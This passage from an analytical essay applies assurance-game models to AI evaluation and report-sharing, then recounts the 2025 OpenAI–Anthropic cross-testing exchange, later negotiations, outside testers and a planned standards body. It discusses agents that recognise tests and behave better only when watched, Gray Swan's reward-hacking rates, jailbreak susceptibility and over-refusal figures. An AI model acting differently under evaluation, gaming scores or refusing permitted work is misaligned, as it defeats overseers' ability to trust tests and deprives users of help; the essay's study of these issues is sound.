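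The result improves further if the client commits to the test by paying the tester in advance and can prove it has done so. The developer then supplies a reliable agent every time, and the client gets 3. The client must also act on the test results. If it hires more than 40 per cent of the agents that fail, the developer again does better by supplying an unreliable one, even when every agent is tested.

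If the client promises to test, it can gain only 1 by breaking that promise, which is the price of the test. Without tests, the developer would have to promise reliability, and it could gain 3 by breaking that promise. With the test, a weaker commitment is therefore enough. The test can also reduce the need for other tools. For instance, a regulator could pay for the client's test instead of punishing the developer for cheating. It is better to judge an evaluation by how much it reduces the commitment or intervention needed for a good outcome than by whether it works on its own.

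These benefits depend on the system behaving the same way during the test as it would afterwards. A more capable system can respond to more features of its situation, so a tester has to reproduce more of them to make the test convincing. Suppose half of all agents play Hare in ordinary encounters, but some of these recognise a test and play Stag in it. If more than a third of the Hare players can do this, a pass no longer justifies playing Stag with the agent that passed. If only 30 per cent of agents ordinarily play Stag, the limit falls to one in seven Hare players.

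Developers may want others to test their agents if passing brings those agents better partners. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that contracts cannot always secure the best outcome when they fail to distinguish all the situations that matter. Agents that give weight to others' welfare can close the gap. Huang and colleagues add that such agents need a way to certify to counterparties that they are cooperative, because selfish agents can otherwise exploit them.

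### Is sharing itself an assurance game?

Sharing can be a free-rider problem or an assurance game, depending on who may read the reports. Suppose two agents each start with a payoff of 3. Producing and sharing a report lowers an agent's payoff by 3, and reading the other's report raises it by 4. If anyone can read any report, the payoffs are as follows.

| Open access | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
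| **Share** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **Withhold** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

An agent does better by withholding its report whatever the other agent does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In a variant of the game, an agent can read the other's report only if it shares one of its own.

| Access only for contributors | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Withhold** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is the running example, with sharing in place of Stag. An agent should share only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will. In general, this threshold equals the payoff lost by producing a report divided by the payoff gained by reading one. If the loss fell to 1.5, the threshold would be 37.5 per cent.

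A larger group makes a pool of reports more useful, although it makes a hunt that needs everyone more likely to fail. In a pool of 20 contributors whose reports do not overlap, each member contributes one report and can read up to 19 others. Sharing is then worthwhile if each of the others is more than about 4 per cent likely to share. The advantage of size shrinks if the reports mostly repeat one another.

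The rule also has to keep non-contributors out. If an agent that withholds its own report can still get the other's more than a quarter of the time, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The same happens if an agent can gain access by submitting an empty or invented report, so somebody has to check contributions.

An agent needs almost no resources to record what its partner did, so the threshold for sharing reports on conduct may be low. Developers' tests take staff and computing time, and sharing the results is much riskier because they may reveal weaknesses to competitors.

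### False reports and retaliation

A reporting system can fail if agents lie, even if it takes few resources to run. Suppose honest reports are right 95 per cent of the time, dishonest agents report the opposite of what they saw, and readers cannot tell the two kinds of report apart. If half the population plays Stag, reports no longer justify playing Stag once 22 per cent of them are dishonest. If 30 per cent of the population plays Stag, that threshold falls to 8 per cent.

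A false report can also become true. If a Stag player gets a bad report, its partners hunt hare, so it gets nothing when it hunts stag. An agent that learns from experience will then switch to Hare, and later reports will confirm the first one.

Agents may also keep quiet about bad behaviour because they fear a bad report in return. If half of all bad behaviour goes unreported and readers take silence as approval, a partner with no complaints against it is only 67 per cent likely to play Stag in an evenly split population. eBay had this problem when buyers and sellers rated each other, and in 2008 it stopped letting sellers post negative ratings of buyers. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found that ratings are more informative when neither side can see the other's before giving its own, a rule that software agents could easily follow.

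### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the best-documented exchange between developers, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

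Each company switched off some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They also shared their results with each other before publication. However, Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on that reasoning.

Each company published results in which the other's models did well. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These mixed results make it less likely that either company was simply using the exchange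 to promote itself.

The results are hard to combine into one judgement because the two companies measured different things, and their tests support opposite conclusions about which company's models refuse too much. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 refused requests inappropriately most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused far more often than OpenAI's, in up to 70 per cent of cases.

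Testers were also less familiar with the other company's models than with their own. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Bowman and colleagues say their own set-up almost certainly caused these errors. OpenAI likewise warned against exact comparisons and called for more standardised testing software.

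The exchange had elements of both games in the tables above. Each company gave the other access to its models, so both had an incentive to reciprocate. But they also published their findings, so other developers could learn from them without contributing anything. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the effort it takes. They saw more promise in publishing test materials, which reaches more developers but gives none of them a reason to publish in return.

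### What happened after the exchange

At the time, both companies planned to widen their joint testing and hoped that other developers would adopt similar arrangements, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped it would become a "regular practice". But shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. The withdrawal shows that commercial rivalry can interrupt the access such exchanges depend on, even without a dispute over the test results.

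The companies later came close to a more formal arrangement. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described a legally binding agreement under which each could test the other's commercial models but not keep the data, and treated the talks as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed an account that the deal had reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, fits the second account better.

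Ehsan suggests two obstacles. The first is that a company testing a rival's model could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, though the proposed ban on keeping data seems to address this. The second is legal liability. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, the warning could later be used as evidence against the company. A company that stays out of the exchange avoids that risk. Ehsan writes for investors and relies on second-hand coverage, so these reasons for the failure are plausible but not established.

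The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange by late 2026. The first set a precedent by showing that two rivals could share evaluations, but one exchange and one apparently abandoned contract are not a convention, which would require developers to share regularly because they expect others to do the same.

Outside testing did grow, but mainly through specialist organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first to receive what OpenAI calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Using specialists avoids giving a competitor the same access, but it doesn't guarantee that results become public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that in early October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what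 such evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much testing also remains inside the companies.

Some evaluation results can be published without any agreement between developers. The testing company Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments and decides what to conclude from them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's figures for reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using the same tests for every model solves the problem of incompatible standards, but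 a low rate of reward hacking is only indirect evidence that an agent will cooperate in an assurance game.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that work on one was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

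The body's rules on access could determine which game its members play. If the body let developers see one another's results only after submitting their own, sharing would become an assurance game, and three large founding members might give others enough confidence to join. If it published everything, more people could use the results, but it would need some other way to make developers contribute.
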